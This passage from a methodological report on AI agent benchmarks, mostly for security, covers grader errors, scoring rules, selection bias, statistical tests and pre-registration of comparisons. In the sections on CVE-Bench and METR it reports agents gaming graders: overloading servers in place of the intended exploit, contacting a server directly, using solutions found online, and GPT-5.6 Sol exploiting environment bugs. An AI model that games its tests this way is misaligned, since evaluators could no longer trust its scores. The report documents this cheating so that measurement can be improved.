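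The audit covered 660 table columns that the grader had marked wrong. A language model investigated each mismatch by writing database queries until it could explain the difference, and a data engineer reviewed every report. Of the mismatches, 442 were attributed to the agent and 218 to the benchmark. In 156 of those 218, the grader had rejected an equivalent answer. For example, the agent gave a country's growth rate as 0.0441, while the ground truth gave the same figure as a percentage, 4.41. Another 32 columns had ambiguous descriptions, and 30 had ground truth that no reasonable query could reproduce.

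Zanoli and colleagues relaxed the grader's comparison rules but left the ambiguous descriptions alone, because they thought agents should be able to handle ambiguity. To see whether they could repair the 30 faulty columns, they asked three engineers to write the correct queries independently. Pairs of engineers agreed on only 57.8% of the columns on average, so Zanoli and colleagues removed all 30. Changing the comparison rules alone would have raised the score to 61 tables, and removing the columns alone would have raised it to 50.

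A second agent, built on the same model, passed 66 tables after the corrections, up from 41. This eliminated SWE-Agent's lead of five, although the two agents did not pass exactly the same tables. SWE-Agent's failures had guided the audit, but the second agent gained more, so the corrections don't seem to have favoured SWE-Agent.

The audit started from failures, so it was bound to find mostly false failures. In a separate check of 15 columns that the old and new graders both accepted, three engineers found no false passes, but 15 is a small sample. They also examined 15 columns that both graders rejected and judged 7 of them correct, so even the revised score may be too low.

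### Errors in security benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues turned their two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how developers report results. They applied it to ten benchmarks, only one of which, Cybench, was for security. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting. Flaws were common, but these counts don't measure how much each one changes a score. The team measured that in separate experiments, including one on CVE-Bench, which some of them had helped to build.

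*CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes the two main repairs. One fixed the grading of attacks that should make a web application send a request to a forbidden server. The old grader checked only whether the server had received a request, so agents could pass by contacting it directly. The developers became suspicious when an agent using GPT-4o, a fairly weak model for such work, kept succeeding at a complicated task. They changed the server to accept requests only from the application. This affected three tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%.

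The other repair changed the grading of attacks that extract information from a database by making it pause. The grader had checked the database's log for a pause command, but a command can appear in the log without running. Agents now have to retrieve data from a particular column. The change affected nine tasks and lowered success rates by up to 32.5%.

CVE-Bench has 40 tasks, so nine of them can account for at most 22.5 points of the total score, and those percentages can't be falls in the score on the whole benchmark. Zhu and colleagues describe the larger figure, 32.5 points, as an absolute reduction, so it probably refers to the nine affected tasks alone. If so, the total score falls by about 7 points, which could still change a ranking.

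Version 2.0 also fixed two tasks in which the grader had counted a failed login as a success, and one in which an attacker could open the administrator's page without a password. Other changes made the results more repeatable. In the old version, for instance, the application and the grader could start in a different order from run to run, which affected the verdict.

CAISI looked for similar problems in its past runs. A language model searched the transcripts for suspicious behaviour, and people checked each successful case it found. On 15 tasks from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, several models had knocked servers offline with generic overloading attacks instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. The grader recorded passes because the servers were unresponsive.

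In their write-up of the review for CAISI, Hamin and Edelman report that false passes of this kind made up at least 4.8% of the CVE-Bench runs. On Cybench, at least 0.3% of runs passed because of solutions found online. Both figures are lower bounds because the search may have missed cases. They also pool all the models, so they can't be used to correct an individual model's score. The Cybench cases all came from GPT-5 and o3, whose scores were inflated by more than 0.3%.

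The overloading attacks count as false passes because CVE-Bench is meant to measure whether an agent can exploit a particular known vulnerability, even though a real attacker who wanted a server offline wouldn't care which method worked. Hamin and Edelman define cheating in the same way, by the gap between what a task should measure and what its implementation rewards. An auditor therefore has to know what claim the comparison is meant to support before judging whether a verdict is wrong.

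OpenZeppelin's dispute with EVMbench is about the ground truth, not the agents' behaviour. OpenZeppelin reviewed only the part of the benchmark drawn from audits dated after August 2025, since the models were less likely to have seen those in training. Besides the subtraction error described earlier, it rejects three other entries:

- One entry claims that an attacker can drain a pool of funds by calling a function again before the first call has finished. OpenZeppelin replies that every call still reduces the attacker's own balance.
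- Another claims that an attacker can reuse a signed payment voucher on a different network. OpenZeppelin replies that the signature covers the network's identity.
- A third claims that a user can cancel one order twice and collect two refunds. OpenZeppelin replies that the first cancellation erases the owner's address, so the second one fails.

OpenZeppelin, which has a commercial interest in the matter, also argues that four invalid entries are enough to reorder a leaderboard. This is possible because four of 120 vulnerabilities account for 3.3 percentage points on the detection tasks, and several of the gaps that Peng and colleagues measured between harnesses were no larger. But OpenZeppelin did not publish rescored results, and removing the entries would not change the order if every leading agent had reported all four or if none had reported any.

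### Ground truth that grows

Maintaining a list means adding entries as well as removing bad ones, because nobody knows every vulnerability in a realistic target. Conde and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Ethiack, propose a protocol for penetration testing in which the list grows over time. An agent reports whatever it finds, and a language model compares each finding with the known vulnerabilities. One finding may plausibly match several entries, and several findings may match one entry, so an algorithm then pairs them off and credits each vulnerability at most once.

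A real vulnerability missing from the list initially counts as a false positive. Experts periodically review the unmatched findings, add the real ones to the list and rescore the earlier runs. In one target, an XBOW challenge that normally has a single flag to find, the experts listed 20 vulnerabilities. Across three targets, they listed 108.

Conde and colleagues tested the matching system on 50 findings that experts had already classified. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the judge, it averaged about one mistake per run. This is encouraging, but with only 50 findings, the true error rate could still be around 10%. They also used the same 50 findings to choose the judge, which tends to make the chosen judge look slightly better than it is.

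Adding to the list of known vulnerabilities changes agents' scores even if nobody reruns them. Suppose a target has 20 known vulnerabilities, and agents C and D have each found the same 6, a recall of 30%. C also reported four findings that matched nothing on the list. Experts confirm two of the four, so the list grows to 22. C's recall rises to 8 of 22, or 36%, and D's falls to 6 of 22, or 27%. C's precision, the share of its findings that are real, rises from 60% to 80%.

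The new scores are more accurate, but they can't be compared with scores on the old list, so authors need to rescore every agent and state which list they used. The method is also biased toward the agents already tested, because experts add vulnerabilities that those agents reported. A new agent with different strengths may find real flaws and lose precision for them until the next review. A fixed list avoids this problem but becomes less reliable over time. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that explanations of old vulnerabilities accumulate online, so a later model may score higher because the answers were in its training data.

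### Three results from the same runs

Auditors who agree on which passes are false must still decide what to do with them. METR (2026), a non-profit research group, showed how much this decision can matter when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, which again were not a security benchmark. METR measured the model's 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains is the time that people would need for tasks the model completes half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

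METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
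| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three values a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, which helps explain the very wide interval. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication. METR says the review led to no changes in its conclusions.

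The choice of rule can also decide a ranking. The same three rules do not all rank the same agent first when applied to the invented agents A and B, which have 12 and 4 false passes respectively.

| Treatment of false passes | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 48 of 100 (48.0%) | 51 of 100 (51.0%) | B |
| Leave them out | 48 of 88 (54.5%) | 51 of 96 (53.1%) | A |
| Count them as successes | 60 of 100 (60.0%) | 55 of 100 (55.0%) | A |

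Counting a false pass as a failure can be too harsh, because an agent that took a shortcut might have solved the task without it. If the attempt is left out instead, systems A and B no longer have scores on the same tasks, and if A cheated mainly on the hardest ones, its average rises. Counting the attempt as a success measures the ability to obtain a pass by any means, which is seldom the ability the benchmark is named for.

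Each rule is defensible for some purpose, so authors have to state which one they used, and they should choose it before they see the scores. If they have the resources, they can also close the loophole and rerun the tasks, as Liu and Han did after their coding agents downloaded published fixes.

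## How choices made after seeing results distort a comparison

An evaluator can mislead readers by choosing which scores to compare, even if every verdict is correct. Suppose two equally good systems run on several benchmarks, the first happens to lead by ten points on one of them, and the evaluator publishes only that result. Anyone who recounts the verdicts will find the same ten-point gap, and readers will take it as evidence that the first system is better. But an evaluator who looks at enough comparisons will find such a gap even between identical systems.

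Standard statistical tests don't protect against choices made after seeing results. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the systems were equally good. The calculation assumes that the evaluator would have tested the same comparison whatever the results. An evaluator can break that assumption without being dishonest, for example by rerunning a test after a disappointing score but not after a good one.

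### The choices open to an evaluator

Most of these choices look reasonable one at a time:

- Which baseline to beat. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers claiming that machine learning solved certain equations faster than conventional numerical methods. In 60 of them, the authors underreported the conventional baselines.
- Which attempt to count. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, Qwen scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. Gemini scored 0.10 and 0.70. Either model wins, depending on the run.
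- Whether to report pass@1 or pass@k. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9% for the same coding agent. Anyone who set the second figure against a rival's pass@1 would gain 18.5 points for nothing.
- Which tasks to exclude. In an invented test of 40 tasks, A solves 20 and B solves 22. If the server crashed during A's attempts at four tasks that B solved, dropping those tasks puts A ahead by 20 to 18. Rerunning them would be at least as easy to defend.
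- When to stop. If an evaluator applies a 5% test after each of five equal batches of tasks and stops at the first significant result, two equal systems will appear to differ about 14% of the time.
- Which metric to headline. In the XBOW study, Codex solved more challenges than OpenCode with the same model, but each solve cost about $0.40, against $0.21 for OpenCode.

With three possible baselines, two values of k and two rules for excluding tasks, one set of runs yields 12 comparisons, and a reader may see only one of them.

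### The best of several configurations

Take ten configurations that would each solve 50% of tasks in the long run, and test each on 40 tasks, the size of Cybench or CVE-Bench. The standard error, a measure of how far a score typically falls from the true rate, is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.079, or 7.9 points

The highest of ten independent scores lies on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate. The highest-scoring configuration should therefore score about 50 + 1.54 × 7.9 = 62%, although it is no better than the other nine. It would lead a single run of an equally good baseline by 12 points on average.

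Because the configurations share tasks, their scores are not fully independent. If the 40 tasks are easy, all ten configurations score high, and only the variation they don't share can separate them. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would lower the expected best score from 62% to about 59%.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this kind of similarity in 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. This helps explain why image benchmarks stayed useful after years of repeated testing. When some of the same researchers built new test sets in earlier work, scores dropped, but the models that did better on the old sets still did better on the new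 ones. But the main image benchmark had 50,000 test images, and a benchmark with 40 tasks leaves far more room for luck.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much the top score was inflated on 14 language-model benchmarks, none of them for security. Their method allows for correlation between models. They repeatedly drew random sets of tasks from a benchmark, re-ranked the models on each draw, and measured how far the winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on the whole benchmark. They then scaled the result to the benchmark's full size. The top scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest errors came from sets of only 50 tasks.

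On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points, larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. To check the method, Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The average discrepancy was 2.38 points before their correction and 0.73 after it. The correction accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for luck between runs or scores that developers never published.

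In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. The best of 27 equally good, independent variants would score about two standard errors too high. Meta's variants probably differed in quality and resembled one another, so that figure does not estimate Meta's gain. The researchers recommend that the organisers publish every submitted score and limit the number of private variants. Several of them work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they declare this.

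### Testing many comparisons

A test at the 5% level wrongly reports a difference between equal systems 5% of the time. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Comparing every pair in a table of ten configurations takes 45 tests. These tests aren't independent, since each configuration appears in nine of them, but the chance of at least one false positive still grows with the number of tests.

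Holm's correction limits the risk of any false positive across a family of tests. The evaluator sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *IRTIQA* (2026), a study of agents in English and Urdu, applies the correction to each set of three comparisons between language versions.

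The correction depends on which tests belong to the family. The XBOW study's p-values of 0.015 and 0.023 would both remain significant in a family of three tests. In a family of five, neither would if they were the two smallest. An evaluator who defines the family after seeing the p-values can therefore often choose one that keeps the result significant.

### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

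When two systems attempt the same tasks, a paired test is usually more sensitive than a comparison of their overall scores because it accounts for each task's difficulty. McNemar's test uses only the tasks that exactly one system solved. If the systems are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to have been solved by either one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

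In each of the three invented cases below, A solves 24 of 40 tasks and B solves 18, so the published scores are 60% and 45%.

| Tasks only A solved | Tasks only B solved | Tasks with the same result | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 34 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 2 | 30 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 9 | 16 | 0.31 |

A reader who has only the two scores can't tell these cases apart. Authors therefore need to publish the verdict for each task, or at least the two counts of disagreements.

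Even a large gap between two systems' scores may lack statistical support. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports acceptance rates of 21.4% for Gemini and 9.5% for both o3 and Claude, but paired tests on 70 shared prompts detected no difference between any two agents.

The evaluator can also choose among several versions of the test. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robotics paper, follows a common rule of using the exact calculation for fewer than 25 disagreements and an approximation for 25 or more. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares two language models whose scores differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The approximation gave p = 0.049 and the exact test gave p = 0.054, so an evaluator who tried both could have reported the difference as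 either significant or not significant at the 0.05 level.

Fisher's exact test suits results that can't be paired. If two systems each attempt one task ten times, for example, the third attempt by one has no special connection with the third attempt by the other. The two Mythos Preview checkpoints succeeded in 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 attempts. If those nine successes were distributed at random among the 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur 37% of the time, so p is about 0.37. With 3 successes for one system, the other would have needed 9 to bring p below 0.05.

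### How many tasks a comparison needs

An evaluator can calculate in advance how many tasks a paired comparison needs. Let d be the share of tasks on which the systems disagree and g the gap in their scores. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists, the number of tasks is:

N = (1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − g²))² / g²

If the systems disagree on 30% of tasks, detecting a 10-point gap takes (1.96 × 0.548 + 0.84 × 0.539)² / 0.01, or about 233 tasks. Kotawala's slightly simpler formula gives about 228. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 940 tasks. At the same rate of disagreement, a benchmark of 40 tasks can reliably detect only gaps of roughly 24 points or more.

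Small benchmarks also exaggerate the gaps they detect. With 40 tasks and 12 disagreements, McNemar's exact test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the disagreements split 10 to 2 or more unevenly, which is a gap of at least 20 points. If the true gap is 10 points, every significant result with that many disagreements will show a gap at least double the true one. When authors publish only their significant results, readers see only these exaggerated gaps.

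The evaluator should set the gap in the formula to the smallest one that would matter to the claim, and can estimate the rate of disagreement from a pilot. Large benchmarks need the calculation too. Kotawala applied the 80% power standard to the gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions, and 4 of the 9 gaps were too small to meet it.

### Variation between runs and between tasks

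More tasks and more runs reduce different errors. Two systems could both average 50% on 40 tasks for different reasons. One has a 50% chance of solving each task, so its score changes from run to run, and averaging ten runs cuts the standard error from 7.9 percentage points to 2.5. The other always solves half of the kinds of task in the field and never solves the rest. It would get the same score on these 40 tasks in every run, but another 40 might include more of the kinds it can solve. Its standard error is also 7.9 points, and rerunning the same tasks doesn't reduce it.

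Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise (variation between runs) from data noise (variation between tasks). When models attempted the same questions, the difference between their scores usually contained more prediction noise than data noise, so averaging over runs was worthwhile. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test of single runs. Pairing the questions or averaging over runs lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. But an analysis that treats ten runs of 40 tasks as 400 separate tasks can make the result look much more certain than it is.

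Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much coding agents' scores vary between runs. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, running each configuration through SWE-bench Verified ten times. The highest and lowest scores for the same configuration were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Qwen3-32B scored between 21.4% and 26.4% in one harness, so an evaluator could have reported a five-point improvement without changing anything. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes the output repeatable, did not remove the variation.

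An evaluator who wants to know whether a system can exploit these particular 40 flaws needs to consider only the variation between runs, but one who makes a claim about hacking skill in general must also account for how much the results would vary with a different set of flaws.

### Undeclared changes in medical trials

Medical researchers have measured how often published results depart from the original plan. This is possible because investigators must list a trial's outcomes, the measurements used to judge the treatment, in a public register before the trial starts. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked all 67 trials that five leading journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They compared each report with its pre-trial plan and wrote to the journal whenever the two differed without explanation.

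| Journal | Trials | Undeclared added outcomes | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 32 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 53 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 192 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 63 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 365 | 58 | 23 |

Authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes, on which a trial's main conclusion rests, and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying so. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting guideline that requires authors to explain such changes.

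The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it had never required compliance with CONSORT, and that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which had taken Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* cited lack of space for the letters, although trial reports had included hundreds of unplanned outcomes. *The Lancet* took 150 days on average to publish a letter. *Annals* put all its letters online but warned readers not to rely on the project's assessments, which it considered too crude.

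In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre and colleagues analysed replies from 20 research teams. Nearly all the replies contained mistakes about the rules. One team defended its outcomes by saying it had registered them before anyone analysed the data, but authors must declare any change made after the trial starts.

These counts measure how common undeclared changes were in five prominent journals over six weeks, but not how many conclusions were wrong. A 2015 review cited in the main paper gives some indication of bias. It found eight studies that had examined statistical significance, and in half the trials the change favoured significant outcomes.

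The rates found in medical trials can't be applied to AI benchmarks. Evaluators seldom register a plan, so there is usually nothing to compare the report with. Most benchmarks also prescribe a main measure, the share of tasks solved, which leaves less room to switch outcomes than in a trial with a dozen of them. If the model is still available, a sceptic can rerun a benchmark far more cheaply than a trial, but the low cost also lets an evaluator try many more configurations before publishing one. The medical evidence still shows that requiring disclosure achieves little if nobody checks the report against the plan.

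### When exploration is legitimate

The editors of *Annals* objected that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", since a planned outcome or method may turn out to be wrong. They have a point, because no plan would have led CVE-Bench's developers to look for the suspicious successes that exposed the fault in their grader.

Neither CONSORT nor Goldacre and colleagues forbid changes to outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the authors declared the change, and they disclosed two outcomes they had added to their own study. In the 67 trials, authors declared only 13.7% of the outcomes they added.

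Suppose an evaluator tries ten configurations on a security benchmark and notices that one does especially well on web challenges. The evaluator can report this as an exploratory finding if they state that they tried ten configurations, give all ten scores and explain that they noticed the web result only afterwards. They can then test the finding by registering a comparison between that configuration and its rival before running both on fresh web challenges.

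## Pre-registering a comparison

A pre-registration lets readers check whether the evaluator chose the systems, tasks and measure before seeing the scores. The evaluator writes a plan, deposits it with a time stamp, runs the comparison, reports any departures from the plan, and keeps planned results separate from unplanned ones.

### From plan to report

The plan must be specific enough that a stranger would reach the same conclusion from the verdicts as the evaluator. "We will compare the two agents' success rates on web challenges" is too vague because it doesn't specify the number of attempts, the budget, the statistical test or which challenges count as web challenges.

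The evaluator then deposits the plan in an online registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, which records when the plan arrived and can keep it private for a time. Somebody other than the evaluator should supply the date. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a study of how an assigned identity affects the code that models write, kept its plan as a cryptographically signed entry in its own project log. The study's software would not start the main run until it had found the signature and confirmed that the models matched the plan. This guards against the researchers' own mistakes, but the paper acknowledges that outsiders can't verify the signature from the released files.

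Something usually goes wrong during the run, and the evaluator has to depart from the plan. A useful report of a deviation states what the plan required, what the evaluator did instead and why, whether anyone had seen scores by then, and what the result would be under the original plan. For example, a report might say, "The plan called for 104 tasks. The server for Task 61 stopped working on the second day, before either agent had attempted it, so we dropped it for both. Counting it as a failure for both does not change the difference in the number of tasks solved."

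Researchers differ on how much a deviation should weaken a study's claims. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports four registered studies of a language model tuned for questions about longevity. Under the plan for the fourth, any recorded deviation reduces every claim to "descriptive only". The researchers recorded one, so they give no verdict on that study's hypotheses. This strict rule stops researchers from excusing their deviations, but it treats a trivial departure like a serious one. The timing of a deviation is a better guide to how much it weakens the results. An evaluator who drops a broken task might be reacting to the scores, unless neither agent has attempted it yet.

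In the finished report, the headline result and its p-value come from the registered comparison. Other findings go in a section labelled exploratory. A wholly exploratory study doesn't need a registration.

### Templates for the plan

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) presents an early pre-registration template for machine learning, designed for researchers who train a model on one part of a dataset and test it on another. Before training, the researcher fills in form A, stating the question, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. After training but before the test, the researcher fills in form B, describing the final model, declaring any earlier use of the test data and listing changes to form A. The developer of a security agent could file form A before tuning the harness on practice tasks and form B before running the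 agent on the benchmark.

An example from social media shows why form A has to come first. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be almost 100% accurate, because very few posts get that many. When researchers used the same data to predict the number of reposts, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result and present it as a success.

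Hofman and colleagues tested their forms with six doctoral students, who each spent 90 minutes predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. They then asked the students what they would do if a model did worse than expected on the test data. Three described steps that involved going back to the test data, although they had just used a procedure meant to prevent that. Six students from one department are not enough to estimate how common this mistake is, but their answers show that someone can complete a registration without understanding what it rules out.

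*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 choices that researchers can adjust until they get the result they want. Vaccaro wrote the list for behavioural experiments, such as tests of whether models share human biases, but most of it also applies to security comparisons. The examples below adapt each of the list's seven groups.

| Group | Choices listed | Example in a security comparison |
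|---|---|---|
| Agent selection | 5 | Raising the spending cap for one agent |
| Harness and environment | 5 | Adding a tool after a poor first run |
| Prompt | 5 | Keeping the best of several security prompts |
| Experimental design | 3 | Choosing task types that suit the favoured agent |
| Processing of responses | 4 | Retrying one agent's refusals but not the other's |
| Analysis | 6 | Switching from pass@1 to pass@3 |
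| Reporting | 3 | Leaving out earlier trial runs |

Vaccaro argues that ordinary machine-learning benchmarks leave less room for such choices because their tasks and measures are fixed. Evaluations of security agents are closer to her behavioural experiments, since a benchmark may fix the tasks and the grader but let the evaluator choose the harness, prompt, budget and number of attempts.

To show how much the choices can matter, Vaccaro tested whether models' estimates drift towards an irrelevant number mentioned beforehand, as people's do. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of irrelevant number, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions of the experiment. Depending on the version, the models' estimates moved away from the number, were unaffected by it, or moved towards it more than people's typically do. Some of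 the variation must reflect real differences between models and questions, and she calls the exercise illustrative. Still, a researcher who reported only a few versions could have supported almost any conclusion.

Researchers who use her template give exact model identifiers and access dates, the full text of every prompt, the budget, and how they will handle refusals. If they use another model as a judge, they also register its version and prompt. If they plan to test several prompts or models, they list them all in advance and report every result. They can also register a decision that depends on a pilot, such as switching to easier tasks if accuracy falls below 20%.

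The template also has a section on pilots, where researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Vaccaro offers it as an answer to the objection that researchers can test many configurations privately and then register the best one. She concedes that a dishonest researcher can leave the section blank, but completing it honestly gives readers the information they need to judge the result. The pilots should use different tasks from the registered run, because the best configuration may fit the pilot tasks by luck, and rerunning it on the same tasks wouldn't remove that advantage.

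Vaccaro also argues that low cost makes registration more necessary, because price no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. She is answering economists who see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Her reason is a good one, but low cost also makes registration easier to evade. In the XBOW study, a full pass of 104 challenges with Codex and GPT-5 cost less than $30, so an evaluator could finish the comparison in private before registering it.

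### PREP-Eval

Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026), in *PREP-Eval*, place registration within a procedure for the whole evaluation. It has six phases:

1. Set the goals, and decide what would count as success.
2. Choose the evaluation methods and the analysis.
3. Write the project plan and register it.
4. Set up the experiment, pilot it if necessary, and collect the data.
5. Explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and check how robust it is.
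6. Draw conclusions, review the process, and file a final report that explains every deviation.

Evaluators register at the end of phase 3 because by then they have settled the details but have no results. If they registered after phase 1, they would commit to a goal before choosing the measure and the test, and they might have to change the goal if they found no suitable benchmark in phase 2. If they registered after phase 4, the results could influence the plan.

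Evaluators can publish the registration or show it only to a review board or another trusted party. Outside reviewers may ask for changes before the run begins. Carro and colleagues point out that such requests discourage people from registering a study they have already finished, because after even a small change, the plan would no longer match what they did.

Evaluators may change the plan after a pilot in phase 4, and again in phase 5 after a first look at the full data, as long as they document the reasons. A change after a pilot does little harm if the pilot data stay out of the final result. A change in phase 5 is riskier, because an evaluator could see that the favoured agent was losing and then find a reason to exclude some tasks. Disclosing the change would not make the p-value valid again. It is safer to report the registered analysis first and present the revised one as exploratory.

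Carro and colleagues apply the procedure to six cases. Five are existing studies, including one that searched for prompts that lead GPT-3 to make false statements and one on a customer-service agent. The sixth is a hypothetical choice between two face-recognition systems. Three of the cases go through all six phases, and the other three stop at registration. The cases suggest that the procedure suits many kinds of evaluation and can reveal what a published study left out. They can't show whether registration changes results, because Carro and colleagues applied the procedure to the five real studies after publication and made up the sixth.

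None of the six compares agents on security tasks. The face-recognition case is the closest. Its five measures of accuracy and three protected characteristics (race, gender and age) allow many possible results, so a registration would need to name one as primary.

Carro and colleagues advise against using PREP-Eval for very short projects, purely exploratory work or routine evaluations with settled methods. A developer who runs the same benchmark on every new checkpoint could reasonably skip it. Skipping it is harder to justify for a public claim that one system beats another, because other people will rely on that claim as evidence.

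### A registration for two agents

The example below registers a comparison of two invented harnesses, Alder and Birch, on an invented benchmark of 104 security tasks.

| Item | Registered text |
|---|---|
| Claim | Alder solves more of the tasks than Birch when both run the same model. |
| Row labels | "Alder 2.1, Model M (1 September checkpoint), medium effort" and "Birch 4.0, Model M (1 September checkpoint), medium effort". Prompts and tool settings attached. Standard safeguards. Network access to the model and the target only. |
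| Tasks | All 104 tasks in release 1.3, with a new random flag for each attempt. |
| Earlier runs | The team tried four prompts for each agent on 12 practice tasks from outside the benchmark. It has not run either agent on the 104 tasks. |
| Budget | At most $0.75 and 60 minutes per attempt. Report actual spending too. |
| Attempts | Three per agent on each task. Take the tasks in random order, and finish all six attempts at one task before starting the next. |
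| Primary measure | Alder's pass@1 minus Birch's, each averaged over the three attempts. |
| Test | Two-sided sign-flip test across tasks, at the 5% level. |
| Refusals and errors | Count a refusal as a failure. After a server error, repeat the attempt once. Count a second error as a failure. |
| Broken tasks | Before the run, check that a reference solution passes every task, and repair any task where it fails. If a task breaks later, ask a reviewer who hasn't seen the verdicts whether to drop it for both agents. Report the result with and without it. |
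| Wrong verdicts | Ask a reviewer who doesn't know which agent made each attempt to check every pass and every failure. Count a looked-up solution as a failure. |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 624 attempts. Do not compare the scores before then. |
| Withdrawn model | If the provider withdraws or replaces Model M, stop. Analyse the completed tasks if there are at least 80. Otherwise, report the results as exploratory. Do not substitute another model. |
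| Exploratory results | Pass@3, cost per solved task, and scores by type of flaw. |

McNemar's test needs one verdict per agent on each task, so it doesn't suit three attempts per task. The sign-flip test starts by subtracting Birch's passes from Alder's on each task, which gives a number from −3 to 3. If the agents were equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. A program therefore flips the signs at random 10,000 times and adds up the differences each time. The p-value is the share of those totals that are at least as far from zero as the observed total.

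If the provider withdraws the model partway through, the registered order means that every completed task has results for both agents, and the completed tasks are a random sample of the benchmark. If Alder went through the whole benchmark first, a withdrawal halfway could leave Birch with no scores. The registered order also makes any unannounced change on the provider's servers likely to affect the two agents about equally.

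The evaluators can calculate beforehand how large a gap the comparison can detect. If the agents disagree on 30% of tasks, the formula in the previous section gives a detectable gap of about 15 points for 104 tasks and 17 points for 80. The formula assumes one attempt per agent, so three attempts should make somewhat smaller gaps detectable. If the test finds no significant difference, the evaluators should report that they detected none, not that the agents are equal.

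The 624 attempts would cost at most $468. At the average costs in the XBOW study, three passes each with Codex and OpenCode would come to about $119. Writing the registration also takes time, but the evaluators would have to make most of these decisions anyway, and it is better to notice a missing rule before the run than after it.

### Proving that the plan came first

Evaluators sometimes need to keep a plan private, for example because a competitor might copy it or it contains secret test tasks. A hash commitment lets them commit to the text without publishing it. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string.

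The evaluator adds a long random number to the plan, computes the hash of the whole file and has an independent service timestamp the hash. After the run, the evaluator publishes the plan and the random number. Anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with the timestamped one. Without the random number, an outsider could guess a short plan by hashing the most likely versions until one matched.

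The owner of a secret benchmark can do the same with its tasks and answers. Publishing the hash before any tests prevents the owner from quietly replacing a task after the systems are scored. It also keeps the tasks out of models' training data. If the owner hashes each task separately, they can later release a few as examples and keep the others secret.

A hash with an independent time stamp proves that a text existed by a certain date, but it doesn't prove that nobody had already run the comparison or that the evaluator registered only one plan. An evaluator could register hashes of both "Alder will win" and "Birch will win" and later reveal only the correct prediction.

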